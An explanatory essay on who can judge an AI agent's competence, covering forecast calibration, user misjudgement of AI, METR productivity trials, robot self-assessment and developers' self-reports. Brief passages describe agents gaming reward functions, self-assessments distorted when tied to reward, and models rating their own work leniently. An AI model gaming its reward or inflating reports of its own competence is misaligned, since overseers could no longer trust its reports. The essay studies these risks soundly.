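# Who should evaluate an AI agent's competence, and whether the agent can do it itself

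## What it means to evaluate an agent's competence, and who can do it

Evaluating an AI agent's competence means judging how well it can do a task that someone wants to give it. An agent here is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a delegated task, such as the planning software of a delivery robot or a language model that edits files and runs programs until it has finished a piece of work. People delegate to agents partly to avoid watching every step, so someone or something has to judge what the agent can do, preferably before it starts. The evaluator can be the user, the designer, an independent testing body, a second piece of software or the agent itself.

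*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) works through the problem using the example of an autonomous doughnut delivery truck. The truck has to cross a road network while a motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the doughnuts if it catches the truck. The gang's exact position is unknown, but the truck's software can estimate it from sensors along the roads. At each step, the software chooses whether to go straight, turn left or right, go back, or stay put. Some routes let the truck locate the gang first but take much longer, while quicker routes carry a greater risk of capture. A human dispatcher can approve or cancel the run before it starts, but has no detailed knowledge of the truck and no control over it.

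### The parts of an evaluation

Israelsen and colleagues break the dispatcher's problem into parts that apply to any agent. The agent is the software that chooses the truck's moves, which consists of algorithms, models and data, including any approximations the designers built in. The context includes the truck's hardware, the roads, the starting positions and the gang. Separating the software from the hardware is useful, though most people would call the truck the agent. If a company installs the same software on a weaker computer, the software may no longer find safe routes in time. Under these definitions, the agent is then the same but its context is worse.

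An outcome is any result of the run that matters to someone, such as the arrival time or whether the gang caught the truck. A competence standard is the benchmark for those outcomes, such as delivery within 30 minutes without capture. The evaluator is the entity that judges the agent's competence, using whatever information it has about the agent and the task. It applies an indicator, a function that compares outcomes with the standard in the given context, to produce a statement of competence such as "tonight the truck will probably make it in time".

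Competence, then, is the degree to which an agent can reach a stated standard on a task in a given setting. Israelsen and colleagues contrast a vague claim, that a delivery drone can fly far with heavy packages in rough weather, with a precise one, that it can safely cover five miles with a two-kilogram load, at 25 knots, below 500 feet, in winds under 10 knots. A dispatcher can check a planned flight against the precise claim, whereas the vague one averages over conditions that may have little to do with that flight's.

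A small change to a task can affect whether an agent is competent to do it, but doesn't always. A truck that can deliver doughnuts can very likely deliver bread or medical supplies over the same roads, because the cargo doesn't alter the difficulty. If the truck must also save fuel, avoid potholes or obey every speed limit, the earlier evaluation may no longer hold unless its designers planned for those constraints. Some of these requirements concern what the agent achieves, and others concern how it does so. Israelsen and colleagues want an evaluation to cover both, since a truck can arrive on time by luck, such as when the gang's motorcycles break down, or by exploiting a loophole in its instructions.

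### Choosing the standard and applying it

Israelsen and colleagues allow the 30-minute limit to come from an individual user, a company's policy, or a professional or legal organisation. Setting the limit requires information about what the delivery is for, while applying it requires information about what the truck can do. The dispatcher plausibly has only the first and the truck's software only the second, which is a good reason to treat these as separate roles. The dispatcher can specify "30 minutes, no capture" without understanding the planner, and the software can then estimate its chance of meeting that standard.

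The definition names the agent itself as a possible evaluator and does not require an evaluator to be external, so self-assessment is not a contradiction in terms. The standard, however, is external in the April 2025 preprint, the latest of three preprint versions before the journal version of December 2025. Israelsen and colleagues describe the standard there as "externally provided" and count this as a safeguard, because the agent cannot change the standard to suit itself.

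The alternative would be to let the agent judge itself by its own goals. The truck's software plans with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty, in which the designers assign a number to each result. The truck earns 1,000 for reaching the destination, and it loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and 100 for every time step on the road. The software looks for the plan with the highest average total. A plan that is usually fast but occasionally disastrous can have the same average as one that is reliably slow, and a dispatcher might care very much about the difference. Designers also adjust these numbers until the behaviour looks right, so they are a poor measure of what anyone wants from the delivery.

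An outside standard offers only limited protection. When the software assesses itself, it compares the dispatcher's 30 minutes with runs it has simulated in its own model of the roads and the gang. If the gang is slower in the model than in reality, the truck will pass because the data are wrong, even though the test is fair. Israelsen and colleagues concede this and add that if the standard refers only to rewards, an agent could meet it by exploiting the logic of the reward function.

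### Before, during and after the task

The dispatcher needs an answer before the truck leaves, when the only evidence is predictions and past deliveries, if there are any. The software can simulate its plan many times and count how often the truck arrives. More runs, or longer ones, take more computation. On its first trip through a new road network, the truck has no record of its own there, so nobody can yet compare the simulation with what happens on those roads.

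The earlier verdict may no longer hold once the truck is moving. Repeating the whole assessment at every step would take a lot of computation. To reduce it, Israelsen and colleagues describe software that reassesses only when an event occurs that its model rated as very unlikely. A verdict at this stage can still save the doughnuts if someone can call the truck back or take over, but the dispatcher in the example can do neither.

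An evaluation after the run comes too late to help with that delivery, but it is based on what actually happened, and it is the only way to find out whether the forecast was any good. Evaluations from many runs build up a record that the next forecast can use.

### Who can be the evaluator

Israelsen and colleagues list four possible evaluators: a user, a system designer, a computational entity such as a separate module that monitors the agent, and the agent itself. Their definition also allows for an outside evaluator, such as an independent testing institute, that neither built the agent nor uses it for the task. Separate modules are now familiar in software design. *Agent Evaluator*, an entry in a catalogue of design patterns from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes one that developers can use both while building an agent and while it runs. The module finds or generates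 test cases to suit the context and returns feedback such as boundary cases.

The table compares the five. Its entries are tendencies, and a particular user or institute may be better or worse placed.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it costs | When it is available | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | The purpose of the task, past results, and whatever the agent or its maker reports; usually not the inner workings | Attention to each task, and some failures while learning | Before and after; during the task only if the user is watching | Gains from a finished task and bears much of the loss from a failed one |
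| Designer | Code, models, training data and known design assumptions; not every setting in which people will use the agent | Expert time; checks on every assumption can need more computing than the agent itself | Mostly before release, and afterwards from records | Often profits when the verdict is favourable |
| Outside evaluator | Its own test results, and as much of the system as the maker opens to it | Fees, specialist staff, and time to build tests | Typically before release or after an incident; seldom for a single task | A reputation for accuracy, and possibly fees or access that depend on the maker |
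| Separate assessor | The agent's actions and outputs, sometimes its internal states | Development, then computing on each task | Before, during and after | Nothing by default; its training or its owner may introduce a bias |
| Agent itself | Its own model, plan and current state, as far as its design gives it access | Simulated runs or extra computing on each task | Before, during and after, including where nobody else is watching | Nothing if the report only informs a person; possibly a lot if the verdict decides its reward or its next task |

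No evaluator in the table is best in every column. Those present when a decision is made tend to understand either the task or how the agent works, but not both. The outside body may have the least reason to overrate the agent, but it is rarely there when a dispatcher has to send a truck.

The last column of the table concerns conflict of interest, which arises when the evaluator gains or loses by its verdict. How much harm this does depends on what the evaluator is rewarded for. Israelsen and colleagues report an experiment in which people recruited online played the dispatcher. Participants earned money for approved runs that succeeded, and paid a heavy penalty for approved runs that ended in capture and a light one for cancelling. They had a stake in each verdict, but they earned more by judging the truck correctly. If the experimenters had paid them for every run they approved, they would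 have had a reason to approve everything. A maker that earns money on each truck in service is closer to that second situation, even if its engineers are honest.

Software can also assess itself without the result affecting anything it optimises. In the design of Israelsen and colleagues, the truck's planner reports its self-assessment to a person and does not use it to change its own behaviour. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) keeps a similar separation when it measures agents' forecasts. A read-only probe collects the stated probability, which does not affect the agent's tool use or its rule for when to stop. Connecting the assessment to the agent's reward removes the protection this separation gives against distorted assessments.

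### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

Any evaluator can be wrong in several ways, which call for different remedies. Suppose the truck attempts ten deliveries. Four arrive, and the gang catches the other six. Before each run, an evaluator states the probability of success.

Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate. An evaluator whose forecasts averaged 70% on these ten runs would be overconfident by 30 percentage points, and one whose forecasts averaged 25% would be underconfident by 15. Calibration is stricter, because it requires that the success rate among runs given the same probability match that probability. An evaluator that gave 0% to the four successful runs and about 67% to the six failures would average 40% and show no overconfidence overall, but it would be miscalibrated on both groups.

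An evaluator that gives every run a 40% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, because four runs in ten succeed, but it doesn't help the dispatcher choose which runs to cancel. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks that succeed than to the tasks that fail. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any evaluator that always gives the overall success rate, and credits DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) with separating calibration from discrimination.

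The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a plainer reading: pick one success and one failure at random, and AUROC is the probability that the success had the higher score. A tie counts as half, as in the formula that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses:

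AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻)

Here p⁺ is the forecast for a randomly chosen success and p⁻ the forecast for a randomly chosen failure. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The evaluator that always forecasts 40% ties on all of them and scores 0.5, the average score for random guessing. A perfect ranking scores 1.

Two more evaluators show how the measures can differ. One predicts a 95% chance of success before each of the four successful runs and 85% before each of the six failures. The other predicts 80% for five runs, four of which succeed, and 0% for the other five, which all fail. This last evaluator rates the successful run higher in 20 of the 24 pairs and ties on 4, so its AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92.

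The comparison below adds the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), where lower is better. It also adds a payoff of 1,000 for a delivery and −1,000 for a capture, ignoring the time penalty and assuming the dispatcher sends the truck whenever the forecast is above 50%.

| Forecasts | Average forecast | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score | Dispatcher's total |
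|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 (sends none) |
| 95% or 85% | 89% | +49 points | 1 | 0.43 | −2,000 (sends all ten) |
| 80% or 0% | 40% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 | +3,000 (sends five) |

The evaluator in the middle row gives badly inflated forecasts, and a dispatcher who takes them at face value does worse than one who never sends the truck. But its ranking is perfect. A dispatcher who knew this evaluator well enough to move the cut-off from 50% to 90% would send the right four trucks and collect 4,000, more than is possible with the well-calibrated evaluator in the last row. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how a team can use such a ranking from an agent that reviews code, by letting it act alone on the half of its findings in which it is most confident and sending the rest to a person, even if the stated percentages are off. This would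 not work if the agent gave about 70% to every finding.

The Brier score penalises both faults, and a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 shows how much each contributes. The score equals the calibration error, minus a credit for separating likely successes from likely failures, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. With four successes in ten, that last term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The constant evaluator has no calibration error and gets no credit, so it scores 0.24. The evaluator in the last row also has no calibration error but gets a credit of 0.16, so it scores 0.08. The inflated evaluator gets the full credit of 0.24 but has a calibration error of 0.43, so it scores 0.43.

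The truck fails six times in ten in every row, so none of these numbers measures how good it is at delivering doughnuts. A poor agent with accurate forecasts may well be safer to use than a better one with inflated forecasts, because the dispatcher can cancel the runs that are likely to fail.

Ten runs keep the arithmetic simple but are far too few for a reliable judgment. If an agent succeeds in four of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 12% to 74%. With more data, researchers commonly sort forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with the success rate in that bin. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin, is the expected calibration error, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes among its measures of an agent's predictability.

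Overconfidence is often easier to fix than a poor ability to tell correct decisions from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines 554 decisions by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Only 296 of them (53%) were correct, but the model's raw probabilities averaged 97%. A standard correction that flattens all the probabilities by a common factor lowered the average to 53% and removed nearly all the overconfidence. AUROC, which measures how well the probabilities separate correct decisions from wrong ones, was 0.64 before the correction and 0.62 after it. That difference is well within chance, so the corrected probabilities were hardly any better than the raw ones at identifying wrong decisions.

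## Users as evaluators

A dispatcher who learns that the truck has a 70% chance of delivering still has to decide whether 70% is enough. That depends on what a delivery is worth and what a capture would cost. Call these amounts G and L, both measured against cancelling the run. If p is the probability of success, sending the truck pays on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (G + L).

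With 1,000 at stake either way, the cut-off is 50%. If this is the bakery's only truck and losing it would cost 9,000, the cut-off rises to 90%, and a forecast of 70% becomes a reason to cancel. The truck's software could give the same forecast in both cases. Only someone who knows the bakery's situation can set the right cut-off, and that is usually the user.

Users also know what makes a result acceptable, including requirements that nobody wrote down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied programmers working on projects they knew well, who reported that AI tools missed important unwritten knowledge about those projects. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model from Anthropic, often got the core of a task right but left out documentation,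 tests or required formatting. The programmer responsible for the project would reject such work even though it would pass an automatic test of the core function.

Users have a reason to judge carefully as well, because they lose something when the agent fails. The more of the loss they bear, the stronger that reason is. A dispatcher who owns the bakery pays for stolen doughnuts, but when a programmer accepts faulty code, most of the harm may fall on whoever uses the program later.

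This is a strong case for letting the user choose the standard and the cut-off. The evidence that users can estimate p, which is a different skill, is much weaker.

### Inferring ability from one performance

People can usually judge each other's abilities accurately from very little evidence. For example, someone who can do long division can almost certainly add. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said in 2023 that inferring competence from performance in this way doesn't work for AI systems.

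In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) model how people infer an agent's ability from its performance. The observer assumes that an agent's chance of success rises with its general ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. A failure on an easy task therefore counts more heavily against the agent than a failure on a hard one. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent would solve 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak agent 80% and 20%. After one failure on a hard task, the probability that the agent is strong falls from 50% to 33%. After one failure on an easy task, it falls to 9%. This reasoning is sound as long as the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the agent.

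Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that people reason this way about AI even when that condition fails. They took 414 problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for people. Its successes did not correlate with how difficult the problems were for people. The researchers then paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. As the problems got harder for people, predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as predictions for a person, when they should have hardly fallen at all. Participants evidently realised that ChatGPT differed from a person but underestimated how much. They also lowered their estimates more after it failed an easy problem than after it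 failed a hard one, as in the example above.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate AI agents' abilities relative to their own.

A more capable model can therefore give its user more wrong answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who tests the first model may correctly conclude that it can only do arithmetic, and so ask it nothing else. A user who tests the second may conclude that it is good at mathematics in general and ask it all three kinds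 of question. If the user asks equally many of each, the second model gets a third of them wrong, while the first gets none of its questions wrong.

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such examples across 79 kinds of task. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change participants' beliefs, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to. They then trained a small language model to predict these changes and used its predictions to simulate what people would expect from eight other models.

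When right and wrong answers counted equally, the simulated expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.57 out of 1. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, which corresponds to a cut-off of 99%, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. But the difference is very small. At that setting, the scores come almost entirely from questions a model got wrong. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, they imply that the simulated users gave those questions a little over a 60% chance of a right answer. Users' inability to foresee failures seems a bigger problem here than any greater tendency of large models to mislead. All eight models are now old, and people may have learned more about where such models fail.

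### Misuse and disuse

Researchers use "misuse" to mean relying on a machine too much and "disuse" to mean relying on it too little. A dispatcher who sends the truck into the gang's territory because it did well on quiet roads is misusing it. Cancelling every run after the truck stops once for a plastic bag is probably disuse.

Dreyfuss and Raux produced both errors in experiments. To produce misuse, they sorted their mathematics problems into two colours. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI. Participants made 60 practice decisions, seeing after each one whether their choice had succeeded, and then made a final choice for ten problems of each colour. Of the 59 participants who used an AI with a name and a human manner, 34% gave it the problems of both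 colours and 55% chose the best policy. Of the 58 who used the same AI presented as a "black box", 15% gave it both colours and 73% chose the best policy.

Dreyfuss and Raux set the success rates to make over-adoption as likely as possible, so the 34% isn't an estimate of how common misuse is elsewhere. Their theory also predicts that people who project human difficulty onto AI will settle on using it for everything or for nothing. Once the AI outperforms people at one task, they infer that it has greater ability and expect it to do so at the other. More than half the participants avoided this all-or-nothing pattern even with the human-like AI, which suggests that quick, clear feedback helps.

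The mistakes also differed in severity. Over the final 20 problems, the best policy would produce 14.4 successes on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving it nothing. Disuse would therefore lose more than three times as many successes as misuse in this set-up, although a heavy penalty for failed blue problems could make misuse the worse mistake.

Dreyfuss and Raux studied disuse with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice and whose answers are mostly rated as highly useful. They showed about 900 current or expectant parents real conversations in which it had failed. Half saw failures that a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. The others saw stranger failures, comparable to answering that question by recommending a brand of baby food. The strange answers reduced trust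 75% more, even though separate ratings had found the answers in each pair equally useless. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange failures chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Actual use of the chatbot was also lower among parents who had seen strange failures, at 1.3% compared with 3.3%, but these percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

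### Experienced users and METR's trial

Most participants in these experiments had little experience with the AI they were judging. People who use it for their own work might judge it better. Becker and colleagues tested something close to this at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. On those tasks, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

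The developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they believed the reduction had been 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Their error was specific to AI's effect, since they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long. The correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

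This trial measures how much a tool helps its users, not how competent an agent is. An agent can do a task correctly and still slow down an expert who has to write instructions, wait, and read the result, while a fairly unreliable agent can save time if its errors are easy to spot. The developers were not approving everything the AI produced. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

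The trial shows that experience alone may not correct a user's impression. One likely reason is that each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. A dispatcher has an easier job because they can see whether the doughnuts arrived.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) ran a second experiment, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the original trial and by 4% for the 47 new participants. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for this reason, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR thinks the true speed-up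 is probably larger than its estimates.

Developers may also have some ability to predict where AI will help them most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a re-analysis, estimates a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, compared with 6% across the whole sample. This is weak evidence, because it is one blogger's analysis of data with serious selection problems.

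Self-reports remain much higher than either figure. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed that AI made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, respondents gave median estimates between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

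### What the user gains by approving

The median survey respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access to these tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, since a language model estimated the salaries and the answers varied enormously. But together with the developers who refused to work without AI, it suggests that many users have a motive to believe the agent is good enough. Some developers in the original trial said that working with AI took less effort, which is a good reason to use it but has no bearing on whether the work is correct.

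Saving review time creates a more direct conflict of interest. Suppose that checking an agent's code takes 20 minutes and always finds any fault, and that an undetected fault creates five hours of extra work. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 20/300, or about 7%. If the user would do only one of those five hours and other people the rest, checking is worthwhile for the user only above 20/60, or about 33%. A user who thinks there is a 20% chance of a fault can then expect to save time by skipping the check, even though skipping it increases the expected total work. This is true even if the user's estimate is correct, so better information about the agent wouldn't solve the problem. A second reviewer might, and in METR's original trial another developer reviewed most of the work before the project accepted it.

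METR's survey asked what permissions people give their agents and how they review the results. The answers would show how often users skip such checks, but METR had not analysed them when it published the survey in May 2026.

### Relying on the agent's report

A user with no time to check an agent's work can read the agent's account of it instead. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 participants and three older models. Participants saw a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Their estimates distinguished correct from incorrect answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, did better (0.75 to 0.78), so the explanations did not convey useful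 information that the models contained.

In another experiment, the researchers had the models express low, medium or high confidence, and showed each question about equally often with each wording, so the wording gave no information about whether the answer was right. Participants were still more confident in answers that were worded more confidently. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

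The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so an honest and informative report does help. But they improved because the model's information was good, and they would presumably also have followed a model that was confidently wrong.

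Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgements but not their answers, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's original answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues did not let participants skip questions, whereas a dispatcher who doubts the truck can cancel the run, and so could benefit from a good warning without knowing a better route.

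Robots that report their confidence to an operator are meant to help with this kind of decision. Israelsen and colleagues, who design such reports for planning software like the truck's, say there is evidence of clear benefits, but the five publications they cite come from their own group, which developed the method. Any such study should test whether operators' trust matches the robot's competence. A report that made dispatchers more willing to send the truck on every run would raise trust without improving their choice of runs.

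A dispatcher who approves every run whose estimated chance of success is above a cut-off, and cancels the rest, still decides how much risk to accept. But the estimate itself comes from the software, and the dispatcher adopts it unchanged. Requiring the dispatcher's signature therefore adds no second opinion on the truck's chance of success, and any error in the estimate carries over into the decision.

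The dispatcher can recover some independence by recording the outcome of each run. Suppose the software forecasts a 90% chance of success before each of ten runs, and five of them fail. If the forecasts were accurate and the runs independent, five or more failures would occur in only about one in 600 sets of ten runs. Even a short record can expose severe overconfidence. It is much less useful for detecting forecasts that are too low, because a cancelled run has no result. To find out whether most runs forecast below 50% would succeed, the dispatcher has to send the truck on some of them.

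## Designers and outside evaluators

A dispatcher has to lose some doughnuts to learn how far to trust the truck's forecasts, but the designers can simulate thousands of runs before anyone buys the truck. If a simulated run fails, they can find out why by looking at the plan the software chose, changing one thing, such as the gang's speed, and repeating the run.

Designers also know what they assumed. Every design simplifies, because computing power and engineers' time are limited. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the truck's designers might have assumed that it fits on every road, that the roadside sensors can locate the gang accurately, and that the onboard computer will keep working in hot weather. While these assumptions hold, the truck should do about as well as its designers intended. When one fails, the chance of success often drops sharply. A designer who hears that a heatwave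 is coming therefore has reason to worry that the computer will fail during tonight's delivery, a risk that a dispatcher would probably never think of.

But no designer knows all of these assumptions. Israelsen and colleagues stress that a sophisticated agent can depend on a huge number of them, and that nobody can work out in advance which ones will matter or every way they might fail. Testing is limited in the same way. In CSIRO's design pattern, developers specify the requirements, measures and expected outputs, and the catalogue warns that the evaluation is only as good as its test cases. If nobody thinks to simulate a flooded road, thousands of runs on dry roads won't show what the truck does in a flood.

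Designers can also test thoroughly against the wrong requirement. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a robot's plan can satisfy its formal specification even when the specification misstates what the person asked for. A high success rate also doesn't show that the robot respected every constraint on a particular run.

### Checking assumptions while the agent works

Assumption-alignment tracking lets designers use their knowledge after the robot has left the laboratory. They list the assumptions that the robot's software relies on and write code that checks, during the task, whether each one holds. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues introduced the method in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (2022). Cao, Gautam and colleagues developed it further in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (2023) and tested it on two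 simulated robots and a real one. They call it self-assessment because the robot runs the checks, although the designers choose which assumptions to check.

One of the simulated robots has to reach its charger within a time limit, guided by an overhead camera. It uses one program to draw a map from the camera image, another to plan a path, and a third to drive the wheels. The mapping program assumes, among other things, that the image is up to date and that nothing else in the maze is the same colour as the robot or the charger. The path planner assumes that nothing else moves. The driving program assumes that the robot goes straight when told to.

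For nearly every assumption, the designers wrote an "alignment checker" that measures how well that assumption holds at each moment. They also wrote "progress checkers", which measure the robot's average speed and how much of the distance it has covered.

The robot then turns these readings into a probability of success. Its planner estimates how long the rest of the trip would take if every assumption held. Call this R, and call the time already spent t. The predicted total time is

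t + η × R,

where η is a factor that stretches the planner's estimate. To find η, the robot searches its earlier runs for the moments when the checkers gave the most similar readings. For each of those moments, it divides the time the rest of the run really took by the time the planner had expected.

Suppose the time limit is 220 seconds, the robot has been moving for 60, and the planner expects another 80. In the five most similar past moments, the rest of the run took 1.1, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2 and 3 times as long as planned. This gives predicted totals of 148, 180, 204, 236 and 300 seconds. Three of the five are within the limit, so if all five count equally, the robot has a 60% chance of success. The actual method gives closer matches more weight.

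Israelsen and colleagues describe the checks as yes-or-no tests and object that a broken assumption may change the chance of success without determining the outcome. The version that Cao and colleagues tested partly answers this objection. It accepts graded readings as well as yes-or-no ones, and it learns from past runs how much a given pattern of violations slows the robot down, so a noisy camera image can lower the forecast without ruling out success.

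Cao and colleagues ran the charger robot 41 times in each of four mazes while interfering with its camera and wheels. They used two mazes for training and two for testing. In every maze, runs with more detected violations took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. They also tested a robot in a grid maze that could sense only its immediate surroundings, and a real robot arm that arranged nine blocks on a table. In all three cases, the forecasts distinguished successes from failures well by halfway through the allotted time. They did this much earlier for the two robots with a camera view of the whole scene. Alignment checkers helped most near the start, when there was little progress to measure.

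These tests were fairly easy because the researchers chose the disturbances themselves and mostly used the same kinds in testing as in training. The results are good evidence that a robot can recognise problems its designers expected, which is useful but leaves open the harder problem of recognising unexpected ones.

### Where assumption tracking breaks down

Cao and colleagues also changed the conditions partway through some runs, and several of the forecasts failed. In one run, they damaged the charger robot's wheels after 60 seconds so that it moved in circles. The checkers detected the violation, but the damage was worse than anything in the training runs, and the robot kept predicting success for a long time.

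In the grid maze, no alignment checker covered the assumption that the robot wouldn't keep hitting walls. When the researchers added walls, the robot began hitting them frequently after step 29, but the forecast based on alignment checkers did not respond until step 36. With the robot arm, a person moved each block just before the arm could grasp it. The checker for unexpected movement malfunctioned, so the same kind of forecast stayed favourable for the whole minute that the person kept moving blocks.

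Progress checkers detected the trick with the blocks within about 40 seconds. They measure whether the robot is making progress, so they don't depend on a complete list of assumptions and are an easy safeguard against whatever the designers forgot. But they can detect a problem only after the robot has fallen behind, which is too late for a dispatcher who must decide before the truck leaves.

Listing an assumption doesn't guarantee that anyone can check it. The designers of the robot arm knew that it relied on a correctly calibrated camera, but they wrote no checker for this because a calibration fault is hard to detect while the robot is working. The checks also take a lot of work to build. The charger robot's own programs took about 1,100 lines of code, while the assessment took over 2,700. A smaller set that checked only the sensors did nearly as well for much less work, but the researchers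 learned this after building the full set.

False alarms are another problem. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), AI agents write their own programs, list the assumptions behind them, and attach a check to each one. A program raises an alarm if events contradict an assumption at least three times in an episode and more often than they confirm it. In the video game Seaquest, alarms went off in 21% of episodes in which nothing had changed. A more sensitive rule would miss fewer real changes but raise more false alarms.

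*Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) addresses some of these weaknesses by adding a second estimate of whether the first forecast is right. This estimate is based partly on how far the current readings are from anything in the training runs, and it might well have flagged the damaged wheels.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method in which designers supply a model of the system's conventional software and a property that must always hold. An algorithm then finds the least restrictive assumption about the outputs of the system's neural network that would guarantee this property, and a monitor checks whether the outputs satisfy it while the system runs. The designers don't have to guess the assumption, but they still have to get the model and the property right.

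Training produces most of the behaviour of an agent built on a language model, so its engineers can't go through the code and write down what each decision relies on. Companies that build these agents depend more on measuring what the agents do, and they choose both the measure and what to publish.

### Developers' verdicts on their own systems

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" is level 4, meaning the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported no measured area of its research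 at level 5.

Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. This is a weakness because models can be lenient towards their own work. Even with a perfectly fair rater, the index would measure how much of the work Claude does rather than how good the results are.

Anthropic's interests could push the figure up or down. A high figure helps sell the product, but in a safety assessment a company gains by showing that its model can't do something dangerous. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. When METR (2026) reviewed this argument, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative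 one, which presumably made the model look less capable. This may have been an honest mistake, but it favored the company's conclusion.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had met its own goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Whether those tasks count as evidence of competence depends on how much help "under human direction" allows.

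In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) had people outside the company that built the agent judge its work. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

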